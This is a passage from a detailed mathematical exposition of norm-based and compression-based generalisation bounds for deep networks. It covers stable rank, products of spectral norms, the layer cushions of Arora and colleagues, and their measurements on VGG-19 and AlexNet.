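The lemma's condition, now $t\le1/d$, holds for any achievable γ. The output vector has length at most $B\Pi$, and two entries of a vector differ by at most $\sqrt2$ times its length, so no margin can exceed $\sqrt2\,B\Pi$. The threshold is therefore at most $\sqrt2/(ed)$, or about $0.52/d$.

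An output that moves by γ can lose up to $\sqrt2\,\gamma$ of margin, so a strict proof needs a threshold smaller by a factor of $\sqrt2$, which doubles the parameter count. Truncation never increases a spectral norm, so the factor $e$ is unnecessary here, and removing it would divide the count by 7.4. I keep the published constants below because neither change affects the form of the bound.

### Counting the parameters

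Layer $i$ keeps at most $\mathrm{sr}(A_i)/t^2$ directions, and each costs $2h$ numbers if all layers have width $h$. In total the compressed network has at most

$$q=\frac{2h}{t^2}\sum_{i=1}^d\mathrm{sr}(A_i)=\frac{2e^2\,d^2\,h\,B^2\,\Pi^2}{\gamma^2}\sum_{i=1}^d\mathrm{sr}(A_i)$$

parameters. Putting this into the compression theorem gives the bound. Apart from constants and logarithms, the generalisation gap is at most

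$$\sqrt{\frac{d^2\,h\,B^2\,\Pi^2\sum_i\mathrm{sr}(A_i)}{\gamma^2\,m}}.$$

The theorem as Arora and colleagues print it has the length of the input where this formula has its square. The square is right: it comes out of their own proof, and the theorem of Neyshabur and colleagues has it too. A change of units shows why. Multiply every pixel value by 100 and divide the first weight matrix by 100, and the network computes exactly what it did before. $B^2\Pi^2$ stays the same, but $B\,\Pi^2$ falls a hundredfold, so the printed version could be made as small as anyone liked. (The appendix has a slip of its own, a parameter count without the division by $\gamma^2$.)

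The numbers also have to be rounded. Arora and colleagues round to multiples of $\|A\|_F/h^2$ and call the step trivial. When $\Pi$ is large, the tolerated error is tiny, so the grid has to be finer, but only the logarithm of the number of grid points enters the bound.

Unlike most compression bounds, this one covers the original network as well as the compressed one. The perturbation lemma holds for every input of length up to $B$, including inputs outside the training set. So if the original network misclassifies a new image, the truncated network must have a small or negative margin on it. A bound on how often the truncated network has such margins therefore also bounds how often the original errs.

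### A network of five layers

Suppose a five-layer network has 1,000 × 1,000 weight matrices, each with spectral norm 2 and stable rank 10, and that the inputs have length 1 and the margin is 1. With a stable rank of 10 out of a possible 1,000, the matrices seem very compressible.

The product of the spectral norms is $2^5=32$, so $t=1/(e\times5\times32)\approx0.0023$. The lemma then allows $10/t^2$ directions per layer, about 1.9 million, but a layer has only 1,000. The formula for $q$ gives 19 billion parameters for a network with 5 million weights, so the argument gives no compression.

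The lemma is loose, and the cut-off can also fail to remove any singular values. If the 999 smaller singular values of a layer are all equal, each is about 0.19, far above the cut-off of $2t\approx0.0046$.

The permitted rank depends on the spectral norms much more than on anything else:

| Spectral norm of each layer | Product $\Pi$ | Threshold $t$ | Permitted rank per layer (of 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
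| 1 | 1 | 0.074 | 1,800 |
| 1.5 | 7.6 | 0.0097 | 107,000 |
| 2 | 32 | 0.0023 | 1.9 million |
| 3 | 243 | 0.00030 | 109 million |

Leaving out the unnecessary factor $e$ would bring the first row down to 250 directions, which halves the number of parameters. The other rows would stay far above 1,000.

If the spectral norms are 2, halving the parameters requires a threshold of 0.2. The limit on the output error is then 87, against a margin of 1. The stable rank is close to a count of directions only when $t$ is close to 1, that is, when the network can tolerate very coarse errors. At finer thresholds, the bound allows $1/t^2$ directions per unit of stable rank, or about 189,000 at the threshold that brings the error limit down to the margin. Some of this is due to depth alone. Even with the largest possible margin and without the factor of $e$, the threshold can't exceed $\sqrt2/d$, so the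 permitted rank is at least $d^2/2$ times the stable rank, or 12.5 times for five layers.

So lowering stable rank tightens this bound much less than lowering the spectral norms does. Reducing every layer's stable rank from 10 to 1, the lowest possible value, would divide $q$ by ten. Reducing each spectral norm from 2 to about 1.59 would do the same, provided the margin stayed at 1.

A layer's stable rank times its squared spectral norm equals its squared Frobenius norm, so lowering the stable rank by increasing the top singular value does not improve the bound. For example, raising the 10 in $D$ to 100 roughly halves the stable rank but multiplies the squared spectral norm by 100, so the bound gets worse unless the margin grows to match.

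Neyshabur and colleagues compare their bound with the one from the VC dimension, which is about $\sqrt{d^2h^2/m}$. They take the most favourable case, where $B^2\Pi^2/\gamma^2$ is about 1, since the limit on the margin prevents it from being much lower. If the layers are alike, their bound is then tighter, ignoring constants and logarithms, when the stable rank is well below $h/d$. For five layers of 1,000 units that means below 200, which they reasonably say requires only a mild concentration of the singular values. But with $\Pi=32$ and the other figures above, the stable rank would have to be below 0.2, and no matrix has a stable rank below 1.

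### Is the product only a matter of scale?

A large product of spectral norms may be harmless, since the scale of a network's weights is partly arbitrary. Sanyal and colleagues object to the bounds on these grounds. They argue that scaling up a whole ReLU network doesn't change its classifications but can massively increase the Lipschitz constant "and thus the theoretical generalization bounds". They conclude that either the bound has no practical use or one should at least also control the stable rank, which scaling doesn't change.

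The objection leaves out the margin. If all $d$ weight matrices of a ReLU network without biases (constants added to each unit's input) are multiplied by $c$, the product of spectral norms $\Pi$ grows by a factor of $c^d$, but so does every output and therefore every margin. The bound contains $\Pi^2/\gamma^2$, so replacing the margin level $\gamma$ with $c^d\gamma$ leaves both this ratio and the margin loss unchanged. In the five-layer example, doubling the weights raises $\Pi$ from 32 to 1,024 and the margin from 1 to 32, and $t$ stays at 0.0023. The same holds for a network with biases if the biases of layer $i$ are multiplied by $c^i$.

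Sanyal and colleagues quote the bound without γ in their introduction, which may be where the objection comes from, but their experiments use a version that divides by $\gamma^2$. The objection does hold against using the product of spectral norms alone as a measure of complexity.

Training changes the scale in practice. Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, tracked the product of spectral norms in an AlexNet, an early deep image classifier, as it trained on CIFAR-10. The product kept growing after the generalisation gap had levelled off, but it fell when divided by the margins.

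Rescaling single units is a more serious problem, because it can change the bound while the network's function and margins stay the same. Let the first weight matrix be $D$ and the second the 101 × 101 identity. The product of the spectral norms is 10 and the stable ranks add up to $2+101=103$. Dividing the row of $D$ that contains the 10 by $\sqrt{10}$ and multiplying the matching column of the identity by $\sqrt{10}$ gives both matrices one singular value of $\sqrt{10}$ and a hundred of 1. The product of the spectral norms is still 10, but each stable rank is now 11, so the sum drops from 103 to 22. The theorem remains valid, since it holds for all weights at once and one can use whichever rescaling gives the lowest value.

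### The original proofs

The product of spectral norms appears in both original proofs, which use different methods. This suggests that it is not just an artefact of truncation in the compression proof, although that proof is crude.

Neyshabur and colleagues add noise to the weights instead of removing directions. In their PAC-Bayes argument the prior $P$ is a Gaussian centred on zero, with the same standard deviation $s$ for every weight. The distribution $Q$ is the same Gaussian centred on the trained weights. The divergence between them is the squared distance between the two centres divided by $2s^2$:

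$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)=\frac{1}{2s^2}\sum_{i=1}^d\|A_i\|_F^2.$$

More noise makes this smaller, so they want the largest $s$ that the network can tolerate. An $h\times h$ matrix of such noise has a spectral norm of at most $s\sqrt{2h\ln(4dh)}$, in all the layers at once, with probability at least one half. The perturbation lemma turns that into a limit on the change in the output, and they require it to be at most $\gamma/4$. Rebalancing the layers so that they all have the same spectral norm β gives, approximately,

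$$s=\frac{\gamma}{42\,d\,B\,\beta^{d-1}\sqrt{h\ln(4dh)}}.$$

Substituting this into the divergence gives $\beta^{2d} = \Pi^2$ times the sum of $\|A_i\|_F^2/\beta^2$, which is the sum of the stable ranks. Here stable rank measures how far the weights are from zero relative to a noise level proportional to the spectral norm, rather than counting directions. The width $h$ comes from the spectral norm of the noise, whereas in the compression proof it is the storage needed for each direction.

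In the five-layer example, $s$ is about 0.000003 and a typical weight is about 0.006, so the network is guaranteed to tolerate only noise about 2,000 times smaller than a typical weight.

Two technical steps complete the proof. The prior can't depend on the trained weights, but $s$ depends on them through β, so Neyshabur and colleagues prove the bound for each β on a grid fixed in advance and take a union bound over the grid. To get from the noisy network back to the original, they keep only the noise draws that change every score by less than $\gamma/4$, which at least half of the draws do. This restriction at most roughly doubles the divergence, and it ensures that the original network's errors don't exceed the noisy network's errors at a margin of $\gamma/2$.

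Bartlett and colleagues use covering numbers. A cover of a class of networks is a finite list such that every network in the class has a neighbour on the list whose outputs on the training inputs are within ε of its own. It plays the role of the list of compressed networks. To cover a single layer, they use a result known as Maurey's lemma, which approximates a matrix by an average of a few very simple matrices drawn at random. They then go up the network layer by layer. As in the perturbation lemma, each layer stretches the existing error by its spectral norm and adds a new one, and that brings in the product again. Standard tools turn the size of the cover into a bound on the gap. Apart from logarithms it is

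$$\frac{B\,\Pi}{\gamma\sqrt m}\left(\sum_{i=1}^d\left(\frac{\|A_i^\top\|_{2,1}}{\|A_i\|_2}\right)^{2/3}\right)^{3/2}.$$

The (2,1)-norm $\|A^\top\|_{2,1}$ is the sum of the lengths of the rows of $A$. Each row holds the incoming weights of one unit. The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of the squares of these lengths. For a matrix with $h$ rows, the squared ratio $\|A^\top\|_{2,1}^2/\|A\|_2^2$ therefore lies between $\mathrm{sr}(A)$ and $h\,\mathrm{sr}(A)$. It equals $h\,\mathrm{sr}(A)$ when all rows have the same length and $\mathrm{sr}(A)$ when only one row is non-zero.

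The row lengths of $D$ add up to 110, so the squared ratio is 121, while width times stable rank is $101\times2=202$. Rotating the output of $D$ so that all rows have equal length would raise the squared ratio to 202 and leave the stable rank at 2. This is because the (2,1)-norm depends on how the weights are shared among the units, and stable rank does not.

Because of these inequalities, the stable-rank bound is never better than the (2,1)-norm bound, ignoring logarithmic factors, and Bartlett and colleagues show how to derive the stable-rank bound from their (2,1)-norm bound. An earlier version of their theorem used the sum of the absolute values of all the weights, and Neyshabur and colleagues' stable-rank bound was better than that version for dense matrices. Neyshabur and colleagues acknowledge that the revised version is always at least as good as their own bound.

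Bartlett and colleagues also allow each layer a reference matrix $M_i$, fixed in advance, and replace $A_i$ with $A_i-M_i$ in the numerator. The reference can be, for example, the random initial weights, in which case the term reflects how far training moved the layer. Because the denominator still uses $A_i$, the term is no longer a stable rank.

### Can a better proof remove the product?

Bartlett and colleagues consider the class of all ReLU networks whose product of spectral norms is at most some number $r$. They prove that the Rademacher complexity of this class, a standard measure of how well its members can match random plus and minus signs on the training inputs, is at least proportional to $r$. So a proof that uses only the product of the norms can't remove the bound's dependence on it. The result concerns the worst networks in a very large class, and a better bound may be possible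 using more information about a particular trained network. The lower bound also contains no counterpart of the (2,1)-norm or the stable rank, so it doesn't show that those terms are necessary.

More recent bounds improve the other factors more readily than this one. *Towards A Unified PAC-Bayesian Framework for Norm-based Generalization Bounds* allows larger noise in directions to which the outputs are less sensitive. In one version, for networks that are sensitive in only a few directions, the number of classes replaces the width. For CIFAR-10 and layers of 1,000 units, that would divide the numerator by 100, but the numerator would still contain $\Pi^2\sum_i\mathrm{sr}(A_i)$, and $\Pi^2$ is 1,024 in the example.

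Ledent and colleagues do reduce the product's role. Their proof also splits each matrix at a singular-value threshold, but it doesn't throw the small part away. It counts parameters for the large singular values and uses a norm-based argument for the rest. The measure of rank that results is

$$\sum_j\left(\frac{\sigma_j}{\sigma_1}\right)^p,$$

where one can choose $p$ between 0 and 2 for each layer after training. At $p=2$ this is exactly the stable rank, and as $p$ goes to 0 it approaches the ordinary rank. For $D$ it is 2 at $p=2$, 11 at $p=1$ and 101 at $p=0$.

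Under the square root, the product of spectral norms has the exponent $2p/(p+2)$ instead of the 2 in Neyshabur and colleagues' bound. This exponent is 1 at $p=2$, two thirds at $p=1$ and zero at $p=0$. At $p=0$ the product disappears except from logarithms, and the number of examples needed grows as width times rank times depth squared. This improves on counting every weight if the layers are close to low rank in the ordinary sense. But the smaller $p$ is, the more the small singular values add to the measure of rank. In the five-layer example, where each layer has 999 equal smaller singular values, setting $p=0$ removes the factor of 32 but raises the measure of rank in each layer from 10 to 1,000.

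## How do Arora and co-authors avoid the worst-case error estimate?

The earlier bounds contain the product of spectral norms because their proofs treat every error as if it pointed in the direction that each later layer stretches most. In the five-layer example, where every spectral norm is 2, an input error of length 0.1 could grow to length 3.2 at the output, three times the margin.

A random error spreads over all directions, and a layer of low stable rank stretches most directions only weakly. If the layer's real input lies along the strongly stretched directions, the layer magnifies the input more than the error, and the relative error shrinks. Arora and colleagues observed this in VGG-19, an image classifier with 19 layers of weights, trained on CIFAR-10. They added Gaussian noise to the input of one layer, scaled to 10% of that input's length, and tracked the relative error in all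 the layers above. The relative error fell rapidly, whichever layer received the noise.

The proof by Arora and co-authors compresses each layer so that the error looks random, and relies on measured properties of the trained network to keep that error from growing.

### Noise sensitivity

Let $M$ be a matrix, or any other map between vectors, and let $\eta$ be a vector of independent Gaussian entries with variance 1. The noise sensitivity of $M$ at an input $x$ is

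$$\psi(M,x)=\mathbb E_\eta\left[\frac{\|M(x+\eta\|x\|)-M(x)\|^2}{\|M(x)\|^2}\right],$$

the average squared error in the output relative to the squared length of the output. If $M$ is a matrix, then

$$\psi(M,x)=\frac{\|M\|_F^2\,\|x\|^2}{\|Mx\|^2}\;\ge\;\mathrm{sr}(M).$$

This is Proposition 3.1 of the paper. Since $M$ is linear, the error in the output is $\|x\|M\eta$. The $p$-th entry of $M\eta$ is $\sum_q M_{pq}\eta_q$, which has mean zero and variance $\sum_q M_{pq}^2$. Summing these variances over $p$ gives $\|M\|_F^2$, so the expected squared error is $\|x\|^2\|M\|_F^2$. Dividing by $\|Mx\|^2$ gives the formula. The inequality follows because $\|Mx\|$ is at most $\|M\|_2\|x\|$, with equality when $x$ lies along the direction that $M$ stretches most.

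The matrix $D$, with one diagonal entry of 10 and a hundred of 1, has a squared Frobenius norm of 200 and a stable rank of 2. For an input of length 1 along the strong direction, $\|Dx\|^2$ is 100 and the noise sensitivity is 2. Along any weak direction, $\|Dx\|^2$ is 1 and the sensitivity is 200. If an input has a tenth of its squared length in the strong direction and the rest in weak ones, the sensitivity is about 18.

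The noise in this definition is much longer than the signal, because the squared length of $\eta$ averages $n$ for a matrix with $n$ columns. Noise whose length is a fraction $a$ of the input's length gives a typical relative error of $a\sqrt{\psi/n}$ in the output. With 10% noise, $D$ reduces the relative error to 1.4% for an input along the strong direction and increases it to 14% for one along a weak direction. When the sensitivity is $n$, here 101, the relative error is the same in the output as in the input, which is the case for a rotation at every input.

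A low stable rank makes damping possible, but the data must also line up with the strong directions. Sensitivity is high along the weak directions of $D$ even though its stable rank is low. Low sensitivity at even one input does imply a low stable rank, because the sensitivity is never smaller than the stable rank.

### The four conditions

Let $x^i$ be the vector at layer $i$ before the ReLU step $\phi$, so that $x^i=A_i\phi(x^{i-1})$, and let $x^j$ be the vector at a higher layer. The superscripts are labels, not powers. Arora and colleagues define four quantities, all measured on the training set $S$.

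**Layer cushion.** For each training input $x$, let $z=\phi(x^{i-1})$ be the vector that layer $i$ receives. The layer cushion is

$$\mu_i=\min_{x\in S}\frac{\|A_iz\|}{\|A_i\|_F\,\|z\|}.$$

By Proposition 3.1, $1/\mu_i^2$ is the largest noise sensitivity of $A_i$ over the inputs it receives from the training images. A large cushion means that the layer passes on all of these inputs strongly compared with random noise. The cushion of $D$ would be $1/\sqrt2$, or 0.71, if every input lay along the strong direction, but a single input along a weak direction would lower it to 0.07.

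Multiplying the whole matrix by a constant doesn't change the cushion, but rescaling a single unit can. The rescaling that turned $D$ into the identity raises the sensitivity at the strong direction from 2 to 101.

**Interlayer cushion.** Noise also has to travel through the layers above. As long as no ReLU unit switches on or off, the part of the network from layer $i$ to layer $j$ acts on $x^i$ as a matrix, the Jacobian $J^{i,j}$, whose entries say how fast each output changes with each input. Leaving out biases, $x^j=J^{i,j}x^i$. The interlayer cushion is the same ratio as before, with the Jacobian in place of the weight matrix:

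$$\mu_{i,j}=\min_{x\in S}\frac{\|J^{i,j}x^i\|}{\|J^{i,j}\|_F\,\|x^i\|}.$$

The minimal interlayer cushion $\mu_{i\to}$ is the smallest of the interlayer cushions $\mu_{i,j}$ over all $j\ge i$. For $j=i$, the Jacobian is the identity matrix, whose Frobenius norm is $\sqrt{h}$ for a layer of width $h$, so $\mu_{i,i}=1/\sqrt h$ and $\mu_{i\to}$ is at most $1/\sqrt h$. It equals $1/\sqrt h$ exactly when random noise in layer $i$ doesn't grow, relative to the signal, on the way to any higher layer.

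The **activation contraction** $c$ measures how much the ReLU step shortens the signal. It is the largest value of $\|x^i\|/\|\phi(x^i)\|$ over all layers and training inputs. If positive and negative entries contribute equally to the signal's length, the ratio is $\sqrt2$. The proof relies on a small $c$ because when the ReLU step removes most of the signal, the noise becomes larger relative to what remains.

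**Interlayer smoothness.** Noise can switch units on or off, and then the Jacobian no longer describes the network exactly. Write $M^{i,j}$ for what the network actually computes between layers $i$ and $j$. The smoothness $\rho$ is the largest number such that, with high probability over the noise $\eta$ from the compression, for every pair of layers $i<j$ and every training input,

$$\frac{\|M^{i,j}(x^i+\eta)-J^{i,j}(x^i+\eta)\|}{\|x^j\|}\;\le\;\frac1\rho\cdot\frac{\|\eta\|}{\|x^i\|}.$$

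The published definition of $\rho$ has "smallest" where it needs "largest". If the noise is 10% of the signal and $\rho$ is 20, units switching on or off add a relative error of at most 0.5%. The theorem requires $\rho\ge3d$, which is 15 for a five-layer network and 57 for a 19-layer one.

For a single layer, if the switching error points in the worst direction, Arora and colleagues can guarantee only that $\rho$ is at least $\mu\sqrt{\mathrm{sr}}/c$, where $\mu$ and $\mathrm{sr}$ are the cushion and stable rank of the next weight matrix and $c$ is the contraction. (They print the stable rank without the square root, but the ratio $\|A\|_F/\|A\|_2$ in their derivation is its square root.) This lower bound can't exceed 1, since $\mu$ is at most $1/\sqrt{\mathrm{sr}}$ and $c$ is at least 1. If the switching error behaves like Gaussian noise, the estimate becomes $\mu\sqrt h/c$, which is about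 4.5 for a width $h$ of 1,000, a cushion of 0.2 and a contraction of $\sqrt2$. In practice the switching error is also shorter than the noise, because noise flips only units whose input is smaller than the noise. Whether $\rho$ reaches $3d$ in trained networks has to be measured.

### Compressing a matrix with random signs

Truncating singular values leaves an error with a definite structure. To get one that looks random, Arora and colleagues use the helper-string method from the linear classifier on whole matrices. Their Algorithm 1, called Matrix-Project, works as follows for a matrix $A$:

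1. Before seeing the data, draw $k$ random matrices $M_1,\dots,M_k$ of the same shape as $A$, with every entry $+1$ or $-1$. These form the helper string.
2. For each one, multiply its entries by the matching entries of $A$ and add up the products. This gives one number, $\langle A,M_\ell\rangle$.
3. Replace $A$ with $\hat A=\frac1k\sum_\ell\langle A,M_\ell\rangle M_\ell$.

The $k$ numbers are the only parameters of the compressed matrix. Each term of the sum has expected value $A$, because the product of two different random signs averages to zero and the square of a sign is always 1.

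For a small $k$, $\hat A$ looks nothing like $A$. The expected value of $\|\hat A-A\|_F^2$ is nearly $h^2/k$ times $\|A\|_F^2$ for an $h\times h$ matrix. With $h=1{,}000$ and $k=50{,}000$, the error is typically about 4.5 times as large as the matrix, so $\hat A$ consists mostly of noise. But the noise is spread over a million entries with random signs, and on any particular input most of it cancels. The squared error in the layer's output, relative to the squared length of the output, is about

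$$\frac{h\,\psi(A,x)}{k}.$$

If the noise sensitivity is 10, the minimum for a matrix of stable rank 10, this comes to 0.2, or a relative error of 45% in length. If the next layer also has a sensitivity of 10, then, ignoring the ReLU step, it multiplies the relative error by $\sqrt{10/1{,}000}=0.1$, which brings it down to 4.5%.

By this formula, a relative error of $\tau$ requires $k$ to be about $h\psi/\tau^2$. Since $\psi$ is at least the stable rank, $k$ must be at least about $h\,\mathrm{sr}/\tau^2$. The parameter count for truncation, $2h\,\mathrm{sr}/t^2$, has the same form, but $t$ had to be small enough to keep the error acceptable after multiplication by the whole product of spectral norms.

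Lemma 2 turns this into a guarantee that holds for many inputs at once. Fix any list of $N$ pairs $(U,x)$ of a matrix and a vector, chosen without looking at the random signs. With high probability, every pair satisfies

$$\|U(\hat A-A)x\|\;\le\;\varepsilon\,\|A\|_F\,\|U\|_F\,\|x\|,$$

with $k$ of order $\ln(1/\eta)/\varepsilon^2$, where $\eta$ now stands for a small failure probability. For a single row $u$ of $U$, the number $u^\top\hat Ax$ is an average of $k$ independent terms with the right expected value, so a large deviation is exponentially unlikely in $k$. A union bound covers all the rows and pairs, and adding up the squared deviations over the rows gives $\|U\|_F^2$.

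In the application, $U$ is the Jacobian from the compressed layer to a higher one, so a single matrix represents all the layers in between. Arora and co-authors compare this matrix's output on the error with its output on the actual signal, which avoids multiplying the layers' spectral norms together.

### The induction over the layers

Lemma 3 compresses the layers one at a time, from the bottom up. The claim is that after the first $i$ layers are compressed, the vector at every layer $j\ge i$ is within a relative error of $i\varepsilon/d$ of the original, for every training input. Setting $i=d$ gives a relative error of at most $\varepsilon$ at the output.

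Suppose that the claim holds after $i-1$ layers, and now replace $A_i$ with $\hat A_i=A_i+\Delta_i$. The proof splits the new error at layer $j$ into the part that would arise if every unit stayed on or off as before, and the part due to units that switch. Write $\hat x^{i-1}$ for the vector that the partly compressed network computes at layer $i-1$, and $J$ for $J^{i,j}$. The error without switching is

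$$\begin{aligned}\|J\Delta_i\phi(\hat x^{i-1})\|&\le\varepsilon_i\,\|J\|_F\|A_i\|_F\|\phi(\hat x^{i-1})\|\\&\le 2c\,\varepsilon_i\,\|J\|_F\|A_i\|_F\|\phi(x^{i-1})\|\\&\le\frac{2c\,\varepsilon_i}{\mu_i}\,\|J\|_F\|x^i\|\\&\le\frac{2c\,\varepsilon_i}{\mu_i\,\mu_{i\to}}\,\|x^j\|.\end{aligned}$$

The first line is Lemma 2 with accuracy $\varepsilon_i$. It applies because each layer gets fresh random matrices, so $\hat x^{i-1}$ doesn't depend on the signs used for layer $i$. For the second line, ReLU never lengthens a vector, the induction hypothesis makes $\hat x^{i-1}$ at most twice as long as $x^{i-1}$, and the activation contraction gives the factor $c$. The last two lines use the layer cushion and the interlayer cushion. Choosing

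$$\varepsilon_i=\frac{\varepsilon\,\mu_i\,\mu_{i\to}}{6cd}$$

makes this part of the error at most $\varepsilon/3d$ of the signal. The published proof has a 4 in place of the 6 at one point. Grønlund and colleagues give a version of the same argument with consistent constants.

Switching units contribute two more terms, one for the network before the replacement and one for the network after it. The error at layer $i$ is at most $\varepsilon$ times the signal in both networks, so with $\rho\ge3d$ each term is at most $\varepsilon/(3d)$. The three parts add up to at most $\varepsilon/d$, which completes the step.

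The switching terms are also why the definition of $\mu_{i\to}$ includes the case $j=i$. The smoothness condition is only useful if the error is already small at layer $i$, before the higher layers have damped it. The proof therefore needs noise not to grow as it passes through the higher layers, but gains nothing if the noise shrinks. Much of the damping that Arora and colleagues saw in VGG-19 goes unused.

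### The new bound

Adding up the $k$ numbers for every layer gives a compressed network with

$$q=\frac{72\,c^2d^2\ln(mdh/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}\sum_{i=1}^d\frac{1}{\mu_i^2\,\mu_{i\to}^2}$$

parameters. The tolerated error ε depends on the margin. If $\varepsilon=\gamma/(\sqrt2\max_x\|f(x)\|)$, the output moves by at most $\gamma/\sqrt2$, so no margin changes by more than γ, and the compressed network gets every training example right on which the original had a margin above γ. Theorem 4.1 follows from the compression theorem. Apart from constants and logarithms, the compressed network's error on new data exceeds the original's margin loss by at most

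$$\sqrt{\frac{c^2d^2\,\max_{x\in S}\|f(x)\|^2}{\gamma^2m}\sum_{i=1}^d\frac{1}{\mu_i^2\,\mu_{i\to}^2}}.$$

The new bound replaces the old bound's product of spectral norms. Instead of $B\,\Pi$, the greatest length the output could have, it uses the greatest length the output actually has on the training set, together with the contraction $c$.

The parameters still need rounding. Arora and colleagues bound the required accuracy by a product over the layers, but this product enters the generalisation bound only through its logarithm. Grønlund and colleagues round each number randomly up or down to a grid with steps of $2\|A_i\|_F/h$. Each number then has about $h^2$ possible values, so storing it takes about 20 bits when the width $h$ is 1,000.

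Theorem 4.1 covers only the compressed network. The perturbation lemma holds for every input, but the cushions are measured on the training images, and nothing in the theorem prevents them from being much worse on new ones. Grønlund and colleagues prove a bound with the same expression for the original network. They define the cushions and the contraction separately for each input, and show that if nearly all training inputs meet certain values, then nearly all new inputs do too. On those new inputs the random compression almost always works, so an error by the original network would show up as a low margin in the compressed one. They also show that when the margin loss is zero, the generalisation gap is of the order of the quantity under the square root, rather than its root. If that quantity is 0.04, the bound improves from 0.2 to 0.04, apart from constants. Their theorem still requires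 the smoothness condition to hold on every training input.

### Where the stable rank went

Stable rank doesn't appear in the new formula, but it still limits how small the bound can be. By Proposition 3.1, $1/\mu_i^2$ is at least $\mathrm{sr}(A_i)$, and $1/\mu_{i\to}^2$ is at least the width $h_i$ of the layer. Hence

$$\sum_{i=1}^d\frac{1}{\mu_i^2\,\mu_{i\to}^2}\;\ge\;\sum_{i=1}^d h_i\,\mathrm{sr}(A_i).$$

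If all layers have the same width, the right-hand side is the width times the sum of the stable ranks, as in the bound of Neyshabur and colleagues. In the best case, the new bound therefore differs from theirs only in replacing $B\,\Pi$ with $c\max\|f(x)\|$.

For the five-layer network of width 1,000 and stable rank 10, the floor is 50,000. The old bound multiplies this by $B^2\Pi^2/\gamma^2=1{,}024$, giving about 51 million. If the longest output has length 2 and $c^2$ is 2, the new bound multiplies the floor by 8, giving 400,000 in the best case. Both figures leave out $d^2$, the constants and the logarithms, which can affect whether either bound is informative.

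How far a network is above this lower bound depends on its data. Two networks can have the same stable ranks in every layer but very different cushions if only one network's inputs lie along the strong directions. For $D$, this difference in inputs changes $1/\mu^2$ by a factor of 100.

Lowering the stable rank can even make the bound worse. Raising the 10 in $D$ to 100 lowers the noise sensitivity at an input along the strong direction from 2 to 1.01, but raises it at an input along a weak direction from 200 to 10,100. Since the layer cushion is a minimum over the training set, one input along a weak direction is enough to make it very small. The theorem does let one leave out a fraction ζ of the training examples when measuring the four quantities, but ζ is then added to the bound.

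Arora and colleagues also suggest putting the random initial weights into the helper string, which can take the bound below the floor. As with the reference matrices of Bartlett and colleagues, the bound then uses the Frobenius norm of the change in a layer's weights during training, which can be much smaller than the Frobenius norm of the whole matrix. The resulting ratio is no longer tied to the stable rank of the trained weights.

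The factor of width comes from the Frobenius norm of the Jacobian in the interlayer cushion. *Explaining Landscape Connectivity of Low-cost Solutions for Multilayer Nets* (Kuditipudi, Wang and colleagues, 2019) uses nearly the same four conditions to explain why simple paths of low training loss connect separately trained networks. It replaces that Frobenius norm with the spectral norm, which makes $\mu_{i,i}$ equal to 1 whatever the width. The change doesn't carry over to the compression proof, because Lemma 2 contains $\|U\|_F$.

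### Convolutional layers

VGG-19 is mostly convolutional. A convolutional layer applies the same small filter at every position of the image, so it has few weights for the amount of computation it does. Compressing the filter separately at each position would multiply the number of parameters by the number of positions. Compressing it once and using the result everywhere would make the errors at different positions identical, and they might then add up instead of cancelling.

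Arora and colleagues make the errors at any $p$ positions independent, although the errors at all positions together are not. They choose a random subspace of dimension $kp$ in the space of all possible filters and store only the projection of the true filter onto it, which takes $kp$ numbers. Each position then gets its own version of the filter, rebuilt from $k$ random filters inside the subspace. Any $p$ positions use $kp$ random filters between them, and $kp$ independent Gaussian vectors span a random subspace of exactly that dimension, so choosing the subspace first does not change their joint distribution. A value of $p$ that grows only logarithmically is enough for the errors to cancel nearly as well as fully independent errors would. The compressed network is no longer convolutional, since every position has a different filter.

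The resulting Theorem 5.1 has the same form as Theorem 4.1, with each layer's term multiplied by $\beta^2\lceil\kappa_i/s_i\rceil^2$. Here $\kappa_i$ is the width of the filter, $s_i$ is the step between neighbouring positions, and β measures how evenly the influence on higher layers is spread over the image. β is 1 if the spread is perfectly even, and was close to 1 in almost all layers of VGG-19. The definition of the interlayer cushion also includes a factor for the number of positions, so the cushion is still at most one over the square root of the number of channels.

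### Measurements in trained networks

Arora and colleagues measured all four quantities on a trained VGG-19 network, which had 100% training accuracy and 92.45% validation accuracy, and on the same architecture with random initial weights. Training greatly increased the layer cushions, especially from layer 8 upwards, where most of the weights are. The other three quantities stayed in a reasonable range but did not improve as much. The minimal interlayer cushion reached its upper limit in every layer except the first. Arora and colleagues conclude that the layer cushion drives generalisation, while the other properties keep the worst-case estimates from coming true.

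They plot the cushions without listing their values, but their parameter counts for single layers allow a rough estimate. The term for layer 12, without constants and logarithms, is 22,735. Dividing it by the layer's 512 channels and taking β as 1 gives about 44 for $9c^2/\mu^2$, where the 9 comes from the $3\times3$ filters. Random filters would give about $9\times512\times c^2$, or 9,200 if $c^2$ is 2, so training seems to have reduced this layer's sensitivity to noise about 200-fold. The same calculation for layer 6, which has 256 channels, gives 13,500 after training and 4,600 for random filters. So training reduced sensitivity in only part of the network, and may have made some lower layers more sensitive than random ones.

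A comparison with random labels is consistent with the bound. Two AlexNets reached 100% training accuracy, one on the real CIFAR-10 labels and the other on shuffled labels. The network trained on real labels had larger layer cushions and smaller activation contraction, and its validation accuracy was 77.22%, against 9.86% for the other. This single pair can't show whether cushions distinguish between networks that all learned real labels. All the networks also used dropout in their fully connected layers. Dropout injects noise by randomly switching off units during training, although Kuditipudi and colleagues write that noise stability emerges without it.

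Other groups have found that noise resilience depends heavily on how a network was trained. Tao, Roy and colleagues (2021), in *On Noise Stability and Robustness of Adversarially Trained Networks on NVM Crossbars*, computed the four quantities for residual networks, another type of image classifier, on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They wanted to know how such networks would run on analog chips, which make small errors in every matrix multiplication. Networks trained on images altered to fool them were less noise-stable than ordinary ones and lost, on average, twice as much accuracy on simulated chips. In *ConwayNet* (2026), noise lowered the accuracy of an ordinary two-layer network on the handwritten digits of MNIST by about 13 percentage points after 10 passes through the data, but by only 4.5 after 500. On pictures of clothing, the drop stayed at about 10 points throughout.

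Small networks don't necessarily damp noise as it passes through their layers. *Internal noise in deep neural networks* (2026) reports experiments on networks with 20 units in each hidden layer and test accuracies of about 94%. Noise reduced accuracy more the earlier it entered, which the paper attributes to its accumulation through the later layers. Width probably explains part of the contrast with VGG-19. The typical damping factor for one layer is $\sqrt{\psi/n}$, where $\psi$ is the sensitivity and $n$ is the number of inputs. At a sensitivity of 10, the factor is 0.7 for 20 inputs and 0.14 for 512.

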